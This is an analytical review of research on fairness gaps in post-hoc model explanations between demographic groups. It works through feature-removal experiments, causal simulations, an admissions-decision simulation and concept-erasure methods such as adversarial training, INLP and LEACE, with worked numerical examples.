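Suppose half of a hospital's patients are men, and 70% of the men but 30% of the women count as tall. Tall men make up 35% of all patients. If height and sex were unrelated, they would make up 25%. Comparing the actual and expected shares across all four combinations of height and sex gives a mutual information of 0.12 bits. Knowing a patient's sex would provide 1 bit, so height provides about an eighth of that information. Mutual information is zero only if the feature and the attribute are independent, so it is a stricter test than correlation, which can miss a curved relationship.

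Researchers have to estimate mutual information from a sample, and the paper doesn't name its estimator. A common one is *mutual_info_classif* from scikit-learn, the library the team used for its black boxes. It scores each feature separately, using the distances between neighbouring data points for continuous features. These distance-based estimates can be negative, although true mutual information never is, and the program replaces negative estimates with zero. A feature can therefore score exactly zero even though it depends slightly on sex.

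Small traces of this kind add up. If ten independent, normally distributed features each predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than guessing, a probe that combined them would reach 0.54, the value the team measured.

### Features that reveal sex only in combination

Even if every score were exactly right, checking features one at a time could miss all the group information. For example, a hospital could disguise its sex column by tossing a coin for each patient, recording the true sex on tails and the opposite sex on heads. If it keeps each result in another column, the two columns together reveal every patient's sex, although neither predicts it alone.

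| Coin | Disguised column | True sex |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | Woman | Woman |
| Tails | Man | Man |
| Heads | Man | Woman |
| Heads | Woman | Man |

If the four rows are equally common, half of the patients recorded as women are women, and so are half of the patients whose coin landed heads. Each column on its own has zero mutual information with sex, so the team's procedure would keep both, even though together they reveal every patient's sex.

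This pattern is called exclusive-or, because a patient is a man when either the coin came up heads or the disguised column reads "man", but not both. The two blood tests that match for women and differ for men follow the same pattern. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses exclusive-or as its standard example of synergistic information, which variables provide only together. Each variable alone provides 0 bits about the target, while the pair provides 1 bit.

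*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) applies the idea to discrimination. In one of its examples, a model receives a random bit and the protected attribute masked by that bit, and combines them so that its prediction is the protected attribute. The paper calls this "discrimination by unmasking". For a similar reason, *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) argues that plain mutual information is a poor guide to the discriminatory effect of a set of features. The paper separates the information into parts that are unique to some features, shared between them, or available only when features are combined.

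Besides scoring features individually, Balagopalan and colleagues tested the ten MIMIC features jointly, with the probe that reached 0.54, but they describe that probe only as a cross-validated model. The type of model matters because a logistic regression would score 0.5 on the coin example, while a decision tree with two levels of splits could score 1. Perfect exclusive-or patterns are probably rare in medical records, and a strong hidden combination among ten measurements seems unlikely. Still, a second, more flexible probe would have settled the question with little extra work. The paper gives no probe result for the reduced law school features.

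### Very few patients predicted to die

The new MIMIC black boxes predicted death for only about 3% of patients, or roughly 63 of the 2,114 in the test set. An explanation that ignored the features and predicted survival for everyone would agree with such a black box for 97% of patients. If the black box predicted death for 3.2% of men and 2.8% of women, the explanation's fidelity would be 96.8% for men and 97.2% for women. That gap of 0.4 points is within the range the team measured after removing the features, so a small fidelity gap doesn't show that the explanations were useful to either sex.

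Before the removal, the neural network flagged about 8% of patients and the logistic regression about 4%. If the accuracy gaps had shrunk in proportion to the number of patients flagged, the network's gaps would have fallen to about 0.8 points, not far above the measured 0.5 and 0.6. The logistic regression's gaps would have fallen only to about 0.7 and 0.9, but they fell to 0.0 and 0.1. The drop in positive predictions could therefore explain most of the change for the network, but not for the logistic regression.

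Chance could have contributed to both results. With about 1,050 patients of each sex and a fidelity of 95%, the measured gap has a standard error of about one point, so gaps of 0.9 to 2.2 points are only weak evidence of a real difference. As fidelity approaches 100%, the standard error shrinks, and so does the gap expected from chance alone.

Chance matters even more for the AUROC gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps of up to 6.6 points to the low share of positive predictions. A low share makes AUROC estimates noisy but doesn't by itself raise or lower AUROC. With about 30 flagged patients of each sex and an AUROC near 0.77, the standard error of the gap is about seven points. The gaps of 6.6 and 6.1 points could easily be due to chance, so they aren't good evidence that the disparity remained after the removal, or that it grew.

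The team tried to rule out class imbalance as the reason the accuracy gaps fell. When training the MIMIC black boxes, they repeated the records of patients who died and again found a significant reduction, though they give no figures. They also balanced the outcomes for both black boxes and explanation models while keeping all the features. The accuracy gaps were 9.5 points for the GAM and 9.6 for the tree on LSAC, and 1.5 and 1.1 points on the recidivism data.

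This is a reasonable answer to the objection about rare predictions, because balancing alone does not remove the gaps. It would be stronger with the MIMIC figures and the share of patients that the rebalanced black boxes flagged. The experiment does not show whether the gaps fell because the features contained less group information or because there were fewer of them.

### A simpler black box and a missing control

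Removing 39 of the 49 features produces a different black box, which may be easier to imitate. The GAM's fidelity to the neural network, measured by AUROC, rose from 90.6% to 97.0%, so its accuracy gap could have narrowed simply because it made fewer mistakes about everyone. This explanation works less well for the trees. Fidelity AUROC hardly changed for the tree that explains the network, and it fell from 84.6% to 77.2% for the tree that explains the logistic regression.

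One could separate the two effects by removing 39 other features and checking whether the gaps fall as much, but the team reports no such control. Researchers who study language models have used this kind of control for some time. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors and measures how much worse the model then performs its task. Its removal method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the property and deletes the directions in the vectors that the classifier uses. Because deleting any directions destroys some information, *Amnesic Probing* also deletes the same number of random directions and compares the drop in performance.

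A random-deletion control can overturn a result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletion reduced performance more than INLP's targeted deletion in two of three cases, so in those cases a drop after INLP could not show that the model had used the property. More precise removal methods did not have this problem. These experiments measured task performance rather than fidelity gaps, but the team's inference has the same form and needs the same control.

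The paper acknowledges much of this. It says that properly measuring the effect on AUROC gaps would require features that are interpretable, fully independent of the group (a probe AUROC of 0.5) and still good predictors of the outcome. It also leaves to future work the possibility that outcome imbalance differs between groups.

### Making the black box fairer instead

In a separate experiment, the team changed the black box but kept the same input features. They had noticed that fidelity gaps were largest on Adult and LSAC, whose black boxes they describe as the least fair. But unfair predictions can't be the whole cause. The logistic regression on MIMIC had a demographic parity gap of only 1.4 points, yet the tree that explained it had an AUROC gap of 8.1 points.

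The team trained new neural networks on MIMIC and LSAC with adversarial debiasing. A second model, the adversary, learns to predict each person's group from the network's predictions and the outcome labels, while the network learns to predict the outcome without making the group easier to predict. On MIMIC, the parity gap fell from 2.0 to 0.6 points, and the network's AUROC for death rose from 0.78 to 0.81.

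The parity gap was harder to reduce on LSAC. The team aimed for a gap of about one point, but a network that reached it predicted a pass for over 99% of students, so they settled for a gap of 9 points, down from 14. Even this network had an AUROC of only 0.62, which happens to match the AUROC after the feature removal.

The next table compares the fidelity gaps for the original and the fairer networks. LSAC appears twice because the team balanced passes and failures when training the original network but not the fairer one. They separately report an original network trained without balancing, which is the proper comparison.

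| Dataset and original network | Explanation | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after | AUROC gap before | AUROC gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | GAM | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| MIMIC | Decision tree | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| LSAC, balanced | GAM | 7.3 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| LSAC, balanced | Decision tree | 7.4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| LSAC, unbalanced | GAM | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
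| LSAC, unbalanced | Decision tree | 3.9 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 7.0 |

Balagopalan and colleagues report that the LSAC tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. With the unbalanced network as the baseline, the gap started at 3.9 points, so about half of the reported fall comes from the change in training data. The choice of baseline matters even more for AUROC, where debiasing seems to widen the tree's gap from 5.8 to 7.0 points relative to the balanced network but narrows it from 21.7 to 7.0 relative to the unbalanced one. On MIMIC, the tree's AUROC gap rose by about one point, which is well within the range of chance.

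Accuracy gaps therefore fell in every comparison, even though the features contained the same group information as before. This weakens the inference from the feature-removal experiment, because changing the black box alone can narrow the gaps. The result is still consistent with the theory, because the actual gap depends on where the two models disagree. Debiasing probably moved some of those disagreements by making the network rely less on features that differ between groups.

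On MIMIC, removing features left smaller accuracy gaps than debiasing did (0.5 against 1.0 points for the GAM, and 0.6 against 1.6 for the tree). These differences are about the size of the standard error, so they are only weak evidence that the information in the features matters beyond the fairness of the predictions.

### A better-controlled experiment

An analyst repeating the MIMIC experiment could start with the control. There are about eight billion ways to choose 10 of the 49 features, so the analyst could draw a few hundred sets at random, train black boxes and explanations on each, and measure the fidelity gaps. If most random sets gave accuracy gaps as small as those of the ten selected features, the selection would have done no better than random choice. If hardly any did, group information would be the more likely cause of the difference.

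The random sets would also differ in how well they predict death, so the analyst should compare only sets whose black boxes perform about equally well. The cut-offs should be set so that every black box flags the same share of patients, for example 12%, the share who die in the test data. For these sets, the analyst could plot the fidelity gap against the AUROC of the best of several probes. A gap that grows steadily as sex becomes easier to predict would be much better evidence than a single comparison between 49 features and ten.

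Another useful test is to put information back. *Amnesic Probing* checks whether a model recovers when it is given the removed property explicitly. Here, the analyst could add one strong proxy for sex, such as height, to the ten features and retrain everything, then repeat the run with the height values shuffled among the patients. Shuffling keeps the number of features equal but breaks the link with sex. If the gap returns only with the real column, the proxy is responsible, though possibly through its link with health rather than its link with sex.

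The test set needs about 7,500 patients of each sex, more than it has now, to give an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gap at 95% fidelity. MIMIC has enough patients if each one is tested in turn, with models trained on the others. The analyst should also select the features without looking at the test patients.

Shuffling the group labels can show how large a gap chance would produce. The analyst keeps both models and all their outputs fixed, reassigns the labels "man" and "woman" at random in the same proportions, and recomputes the gap, perhaps a thousand times. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) uses this method to test whether a difference between groups remains after a single feature is removed. The paper deals with prediction errors, but the same steps work for explanation errors. It warns that the result is not a causal effect of the feature, and the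 same is true here.

The average absolute difference between the two models' predicted probabilities does not depend on a cut-off or on a handful of flagged patients, and the bound from the theory applies to it. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which some researchers would use in place of AUROC, is a risky choice for comparing groups. Many consider it better suited to rare outcomes, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it is not better in general, and that it can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common.

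No published study seems to have repeated the feature removal. The closest follow-up, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), uses the same two fidelity gaps but investigates their causes in other ways. In their work on written explanations, Van den Bulck and colleagues withheld the protected attributes from the language model. This removed most of the differences in how the explanations described people, but not the differences in faithfulness. Withholding the attributes is a weaker intervention than removing group-predictive features, because it leaves their proxies in place.

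A direct replication would not take much work, since MLforHealth's code includes the feature-removal experiment under the name "DatasetDists".

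## Simulations: causes of the gaps and their cost to decisions

The feature-removal experiment changed the group information, the number of features and the black box at once. With simulated data, researchers write the rule that produces the outcomes, so they can change one part of it and leave the rest alone. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues used this approach to look for the causes of fidelity gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many wrong decisions a gap might lead to.

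### The simulated data

Mhasawade and colleagues generated 20,000 cases with four variables. The protected attribute $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. $C$ is a covariate (an ordinary feature) with the same distribution in both groups. $L$ is a second covariate that rises with $C$ and is higher on average in group 1. $Y$ is a yes-or-no outcome. In the hospital example, $A$ could be sex (0 for women and 1 for men), $C$ age, $L$ blood pressure and $Y$ death.

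The simulations used two causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the first, sex affects blood pressure, age affects both blood pressure and death, and blood pressure affects death. Sex matters only through blood pressure, so a man and a woman of the same age with the same blood pressure have the same risk of death. In the second graph, sex also changes how blood pressure affects that risk, so the same man and woman can have different risks.

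The team trained a logistic regression and a neural network on 70% of the cases, once with $A$ as a feature and once without. They then used LIME to explain the predictions for the other 6,000 cases, with every feature available to the black box and 1,000 synthetic points per case. The gaps below are differences in accuracy between the two groups, from five runs with different random seeds.

### Four possible causes

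The first factor was sample size. The team varied group 0's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. The second was covariate shift. The team deleted from the training data everyone in group 0 whose $L$ fell below a threshold, so the models had to make predictions for kinds of people absent from that data. The third was concept shift, a difference between the groups in how $L$ affects the outcome. The fourth was the omission of a relevant variable. The team withheld $C$ from the black box and varied how strongly $C$ affected the outcome.

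Papers use the term "covariate shift" for different comparisons. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), it means that the distribution of features differs between groups, while the outcome depends on the features in the same way. This difference in distribution is the group information that a probe measures. Mhasawade and colleagues instead use the term for a difference between the training data and the test data within one group. Concept shift, also called outcome shift, is a difference in how the outcome depends on the features. A probe cannot detect it because the probe is not given the outcome.

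The simulated concept shift works as follows. Each person has a score, and the outcome occurs with a probability of 90% if the score is zero or more and 10% if it is negative. The scores are

$$\text{group 1: } 0.5C + 0.5L - 0.2 \qquad\quad \text{group 0: } 0.5C + kL - 0.2$$

where $k$ is 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5 for what the paper calls low, moderate and high concept shift. With $k = 0.5$, the two rules are the same, so "low" really means none. The other two settings reverse the effect of $L$ in group 0.

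Under high concept shift, a man of average age ($C = 0$) whose blood pressure is one unit above the reference value ($L = 1$) has a score of 0.3, so his risk is 90%. A woman of the same age and blood pressure has a score of −1.7, so her risk is 10%. If both had a blood pressure one unit below the reference value, his score would be −0.7 and hers 1.3, so his risk would be 10% and hers 90%.

The next table gives the largest gap for each factor, in percentage points. The last column gives the AUROC that the best possible probe for $A$ could reach using $L$ and $C$. These AUROC values are not from the paper but follow from the formulas for the data.

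| Factor | Range | Largest gap | AUROC of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Group 0 is 5% to 50% of the training data | 1.6 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Covariate shift | Training data cover 20% to 100% of group 0's range of $L$ | 4.5 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Concept shift | None to high | 27.6 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Omitted variable | Direct effect of $C$ from 0 to 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.62–0.66 |

$C$ has the same distribution in both groups, so it helps a probe only by accounting for part of $L$. The rest of $L$ is random noise, plus a fixed amount $d$ for members of group 1. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives ranges because the paper's notation could mean either a variance or a standard deviation.

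Concept shift produced by far the largest gap, but the four factors were not tested under equal conditions. The team reduced the noise in $L$ for the concept shift simulation, which made the groups much easier to tell apart. The sizes of the gaps also depend on how extreme the team made each factor, and nobody knows which settings resemble real data.

The comparison within the concept shift simulation is more informative because changing $k$ has no effect on $L$ or $C$, so the features contain exactly the same group information in all three settings. Yet for the neural network without $A$, the gap grew from 3.7 points under moderate shift to 27.6 points under high shift. Group information allowed a large gap in both cases, but the rule linking features to outcomes determined its size.

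Concept shift cannot produce a fidelity gap without group information, at least when the models do not receive $A$. Suppose blood pressure had the same distribution in men and women but opposite effects on their risk. A black box without access to a patient's sex could not apply the right rule to each patient, and it might be wrong about women far more often than about men. By the independence argument, its explanations would still be equally faithful for both sexes. The team did not simulate this case. They also did not vary the group information while keeping everything else constant, which would have directly tested its link with fidelity gaps.

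The largest gap from omitting $C$ was much smaller. With a direct effect of 1.5, the network's gap was 0.09 points when it received $C$ and 1.55 points when it did not. The logistic regression's gap was below 0.1 points either way. A likely reason for the network's larger gap is that its predictions are less certain without $C$, so more of them lie near the cut-off, where a small error by LIME changes the label. Since $L$ differs between the groups, more of these borderline cases may belong to one group. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest instead that leaving out $C$ masks its importance to the predictions, but this is a less likely explanation for a fidelity gap because this black box never received $C$.

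Many of the gaps in these simulations are too small to interpret. With about 3,000 test cases per group and a fidelity of 99%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2 percentage points.

All four simulations also assume that the features cause the outcome. Their results may not carry over to data in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes the signs on an X-ray. The 2025 paper on disaggregated evaluations treats that case separately.

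### Including or leaving out the protected attribute

In the simulations, leaving the protected attribute out of the black box sometimes narrowed the fidelity gap and sometimes widened it. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, at the most extreme setting of three factors.

| Setting | Logistic regression without $A$ | Logistic regression with $A$ | Neural network without $A$ | Neural network with $A$ |
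|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 is 5% of the training data | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Training data cover 20% of group 0's range | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| High concept shift | 0.04 | 0.6 | 27.6 | 5.9 |

(For the first row, the paper's detailed results give 1.6 to the logistic regression and 0.5 to the network. Its overview gives the largest gap to the network, so the table assumes that the detailed results swapped the two.)

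In the first two rows, the outcome does not depend on $A$ once $L$ and $C$ are known, so an ideal model would ignore $A$. But the models that received $A$ had larger gaps. Mhasawade and colleagues think these models learned a spurious link between the group and the outcome. A model can easily learn such a link when the training data contain few members of one group, or only an unrepresentative part of it. When the training data covered group 0's full range, the gap was 0.18 points for the network and 0.08 for the logistic regression, with or without $A$.

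In the third row, the outcome does depend on $A$, and leaving it out made the network's gap almost five times as large. Without $A$, the network can partly compensate by inferring the group from $L$ and $C$. Its predictions then have to rise with $L$ where group 1 is common and fall with $L$ where group 0 is common. LIME's linear model cannot fit both slopes if its synthetic points fall in both regions. When the network receives $A$, LIME does too, and it can at least give the two groups different average predictions. The paper does not test this mechanism, but it would explain why including $A$ shrank the gap without eliminating it.

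Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that gaps are smaller when the choice to include the attribute $A$ matches the causal graph. A hospital should therefore include sex only if it adds something to the other features. The logistic regression is an exception that they don't mention in their summary. Under high concept shift, its gap was smaller without $A$ (0.04 points) than with it (0.55 points).

The logistic regression has a small gap because it is nearly linear, so LIME can approximate it easily. That is not a reason to prefer it, because without $A$ it cannot represent two opposite rules for $L$. Doctors would get explanations that were equally accurate for men and women, but the model being explained would be wrong for many of them.

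The advice is also hard to follow. An analyst would need to know whether the outcome depends on the protected attribute after accounting for every other feature, and even then a law or policy may forbid the model from using the attribute.

### The same tests on income data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the tests on the Adult income dataset, using gender as $A$, weekly working hours as $L$, and nationality as the omitted variable. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models were about 13 percentage points less accurate at predicting men's incomes than women's.

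They could not vary the concept shift in real data, so they tested whether it was present. The link between working hours and income differed by gender at a significance level of 0.1. That level is lenient, and with almost 49,000 people, even a very small difference could meet it.

They then trained models on equal numbers of men and women, with the following fidelity gaps in percentage points.

| Black box | Gap between groups, without gender | Gap between groups, with gender | Maximum gap from the average, without gender | Maximum gap from the average, with gender |
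|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.6 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Neural network | 6.7 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The paper's text reports the figures from the last two columns as gaps between groups, so the gaps look about a third of their real size. This ratio implies that the explanations were less accurate for men, as in the earlier audit of the Adult data.

Including gender made the gap larger for both models. For the network, this is the opposite of the simulated result, although the team believes that income depends on gender in these data. Leaving out nationality narrowed the network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points and the logistic regression's from 1.7 to 1.3, which is also the opposite of the effect of leaving out $C$. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the Adult findings on concept shift and omitted variables as consistent with the simulations.

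The reversal may be because high incomes are much rarer among women. A network with information about sex can put a woman's predicted probability further below the 0.5 cut-off, where LIME's errors seldom change the label. Explanations would then become more accurate for women but remain poor for men. In the simulations, the positive outcome was more similarly common in the two groups, and the black boxes were about equally accurate for both. Mhasawade and colleagues instead point to the more complicated relationships between the variables in the Adult data.

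The covariate shift test gave another mixed result. The team removed men with long working hours from the training data until the remaining data covered only 20% of the range of hours among men. The network's gap rose from 2.9 to 4.6 points without gender, as expected from the simulation, but fell from 2.9 to 0.5 points with gender. The fall may not be an improvement, because a network trained on data with no men who work long hours may predict a low income for nearly all men, since few men with short hours have high incomes. Such predictions are easy to imitate.

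The Adult figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. With equal numbers of men and women in the training data, the logistic regression's gap was 1.1 to 1.4 points in the sample size test but 4.6 to 6.3 points in the concept shift test. This unexplained difference is larger than the effect of including gender. The confidence intervals in the concept shift test are only about ±0.1 points, but they probably reflect random variation between runs. With a test set of this size and a fidelity of 95%, the choice of people alone would create an uncertainty of about ±0.7 points.

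These tests suggest that the data and the black box can substantially change a fidelity gap while the explanation method stays the same. They do not support a general rule about including the protected attribute. They cover only LIME, and according to the paper, LIME's settings and random sampling can affect the results.

### A simulated admissions officer

None of this shows that a fidelity gap harms anyone, so Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a black-box model's prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. The officer does not know the applicants' sex and admits those who seem likely to pass. They compared men and women, who pass at the same rate in the LSAC data.

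In the simulations, the officer's chance of making the correct decision depends on whether the black box is right and whether the explanation is good. An explanation counts as good if it matches the black box's prediction.

| Black box | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.81% | 90% |
| Wrong | 64.97% | 68% |

The two figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with the help of an AI system and LIME explanations. The two figures for poor explanations are guesses, based on the team's reasoning that a poor explanation might make the officer doubt a correct prediction but might also help the officer notice a wrong one.

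The researchers set average fidelity at 85% and varied how far fidelity for the worse-served sex fell below that average, from 0 to 15 points. The larger the fidelity gap, the larger the difference in decision accuracy between the sexes. About 60,000 people apply to US law schools in a typical year, and the researchers estimated that over 200 of them would receive a wrong decision "based solely on the fairness of the explanation model".

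The effect is easy to work out by hand. If the black box is right for a share $a$ of applicants and the explanation is good for a share $f$, the officer's accuracy is

$$a\,[0.9281f + 0.90(1-f)] + (1-a)\,[0.6497f + 0.68(1-f)]$$

Suppose there are 30,000 applicants of each sex and the black box is right for 95% of each, which it could achieve by predicting that everyone will pass. Suppose also that women receive the poorer explanations. At the largest gap, fidelity is 70% for women and 100% for men.

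| Applicants | Fidelity | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions per 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sex, no gap | 85% | 91.04% | 2,688 |
| Men, largest gap | 100% | 91.42% | 2,575 |
| Women, largest gap | 70% | 90.66% | 2,801 |

The officer makes 226 more wrong decisions about women than about men, which fits the estimate of over 200. This is a difference of 0.76 percentage points, or one extra wrong decision for every 133 women. A difference of this size requires a fidelity gap of 30 points between the sexes, which is larger than any gap between groups that the team measured in real data.

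The officer makes 5,376 wrong decisions with or without the gap, so the 226 wrong decisions are not additional ones. Because average fidelity stays at 85%, the gap only moves 113 wrong decisions from men to women. This may well be unfair to women, but closing the gap without raising average fidelity would not reduce the number of mistakes. Even perfect explanations for everyone would prevent only 226 of the 5,376.

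A poor explanation raises the officer's chance of a correct decision from 65% to 68% when the black box is wrong, and lowers it from 93% to 90% when the black box is right. These effects are almost the same size, so poor explanations do harm on balance only because the black box is usually right. They would have no net effect if the black box were right 52% of the time.

A black box that predicts a pass for everyone is wrong about exactly the applicants who would fail. Among these applicants, the officer would decide correctly slightly more often for women (65.9%) than for men (65.0%). The overall disadvantage for women comes entirely from applicants who would pass, some of whom the officer wrongly rejects.

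The estimate is very sensitive to the guesses. If a poor explanation lowered the officer's accuracy to 92% instead of 90% when the black box was right, the difference between the sexes would shrink from 226 wrong decisions to 56. At 85%, the difference would grow to about 650. The calculation also assumes that poor explanations are equally common whether the black box is right or wrong. Real explanations may fail more often near the cut-off, where the black box is also less reliable. In that case, poor explanations would do less harm.

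The officer's accuracy is also not very realistic. With these numbers, the officer makes the right decision for 91% of applicants, but admitting everyone would be right for 95%. The beer review figures evidently do not transfer well to a task in which one outcome is so common. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on strong assumptions and say that studies with real users are needed to confirm them.

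### Evidence from real decisions

The beer review figures come from an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), in which people completed tasks on three datasets with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The experiment did not compare good explanations with poor ones, or one group with another.

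This finding gives some reason to doubt the simulation's assumption that an officer becomes more sceptical when an explanation is poor. If the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, its fidelity may have little effect on their decisions, and a fidelity gap would lead to a smaller difference between groups than it does in the simulation. People might still notice a poor explanation when it openly contradicts the prediction, as one with the wrong label does, but the experiment does not settle this.

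In 2022, MIT News reported that the team behind the admissions simulation planned to study how fidelity gaps affect real decisions. A brief search found no experiment in which real participants made decisions about groups whose explanations differed in quality.

Such an experiment would have to be large if the simulated effect is about right. Even with a fidelity gap of 30 points, researchers would need about 22,000 decisions about each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.76 percentage points. A smaller study could choose cases in which the explanation contradicts the black box and measure how often people change their minds. Those measurements would replace the two guessed probabilities, and the formula above would then give how much a fidelity gap of any size would worsen decisions.

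## Erasing group information from learned representations

The feature-removal experiment used tables, where an analyst can delete the height column and keep blood pressure. A neural network's learned vector has no column for height. Each property of the patient usually affects many entries, which also encode other properties.

The four patients with two test results show why deleting entries works badly. If we treat the two results as a learned vector, the women have (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the men have (1, 3) and (3, 5). Risk depends on the sum of the entries, while their difference identifies the patient's sex. Deleting the first entry leaves 1 and 3 for the women and 3 and 5 for the men, so a probe can still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.875. It also makes the high-risk woman identical to the low-risk man, since both now have a 3. Deleting the second entry instead gives the same AUROC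 and makes the low-risk woman identical to the high-risk man.

Erasure changes the whole representation so that a stated class of probes can no longer predict the protected attribute from it. Researchers either train the network not to encode the attribute, edit the vectors after training, or train the network to collect group information in a few entries that they can then delete.

### Adversarial training

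An ordinary network has an encoder $f$, which turns a record $x$ into a vector, and a head $g$, which predicts the outcome $y$ from that vector. Adversarial training adds a second head $h$, the adversary, which predicts the protected attribute $a$ from the same vector. With $L$ for the prediction loss, the objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{h}\;\; L\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L\big(h(f(x)),\,a\big)$$

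The adversary is trained to predict the attribute, while the encoder is trained to support good predictions of the outcome and make the adversary fail. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's failure counts in the encoder's training.

Gradient reversal is a simple way to train the encoder, the outcome head and the adversary together. The outcome head and the adversary each update their weights to reduce their own loss. The outcome head's gradient then passes back to the encoder unchanged, but the adversary's gradient has its sign flipped, so the encoder changes in a way that makes the adversary's predictions worse.

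The vector contains no group information if even the best possible probe can do no better than guess. Training does not guarantee this. It shows at most that one adversary was failing when training stopped, which the encoder can achieve without erasing anything. For example, if the adversary has learned that a high value in some entry means "woman", the encoder can reverse the sign of that entry. This makes the adversary wrong about everyone, but a new probe could immediately learn the reversed code.

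Elazar and Goldberg found this kind of failure in text classifiers in 2018. *LEACE* (2023) summarizes their result as showing that a new adversary can often be trained to recover the supposedly removed information.

More recently, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) got a better result using gradient reversal in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. They pre-trained a model on 300,000 synthetic tables, treating a random column of each as the protected attribute. The model can then make predictions for a new table from a few labelled rows, without further training. If a user marks sex as the protected attribute, the model should produce vectors that hide sex.

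The test used income records from Alabama, with sex, race and age as protected attributes. A new probe reached an average AUROC of 0.783 on the raw features, 0.746 on the vectors of a similar model without the adversary, and 0.542 on those of the adversarial model with $\lambda = 25$. The paper calls the probe linear, but it was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the result is not limited to linear probes.

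This is still only one kind of probe, and it had little training data. Kenfack and colleagues trained it on 80% of a test set that was a fifth of the data. Their datasets have at most about 12,000 people, so the probe was trained on at most about 1,900. A probe with more data might do better than 0.542.

The paper also reports that vectors from a model with $\lambda = 0.7$ still predict income with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.834 for the raw features, although a different model hid the attributes best. Across 120 prediction tasks, average accuracy was 72.9% with $\lambda = 0.7$ and 68.8% with the stronger setting, $\lambda = 25$. The best model without any fairness training, TabICLv2, reached 77.1%, but part of its lead probably comes from a better design.

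### Linear projection

Projection methods edit a trained network's vectors without changing the network itself. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced a widely used one, iterative null-space projection (INLP), which *Amnesic Probing* used. INLP deletes the direction that a linear classifier uses to predict the group, then repeats with new classifiers until none can beat guessing. One round is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information.

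Each round of INLP also removes any other information that lies along the deleted direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes Mean Projection, a single step that removes only the direction from the average vector for men to the average vector for women. On word vectors, it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

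LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit that achieves this. Let $\mu$ be the average vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors, and $\delta$ the average for women minus the average for men. With two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, the LEACE formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

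The fraction is a linear score for how typical of women a vector is. The score averages exactly one higher for women than for men, so subtracting the score times $\delta$ from each vector makes the two groups' average vectors equal. The analyst needs patients' sex to compute $\delta$, but can then apply the formula to new patients whose sex is unknown.

Suppose a vector with two entries describes each patient. The first entry is 1 for severely ill patients and −1 for mildly ill ones. The second equals the first plus 1 for women, and the first minus 1 for men. The four combinations of severity and sex are equally common.

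| Patient | Original | INLP, first round | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill woman | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Severely ill man | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Mildly ill woman | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mildly ill man | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The classifier that separates the sexes by the widest margin subtracts the first entry from the second, so INLP removes that direction. Women still have higher values than men on average, and a new probe would reach an AUROC of 0.75. A second round removes the only remaining direction and turns every vector into (0, 0), which destroys the information about severity too.

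For LEACE, $\mu$ is (0, 0), $\delta$ is (0, 2), and the score is half the difference between the second entry and the first. For the severely ill woman, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 × (0, 2) from (1, 2) gives (1, 1). Mean Projection also hides sex and keeps severity, but it discards the second entry. Its average squared change to the vectors is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

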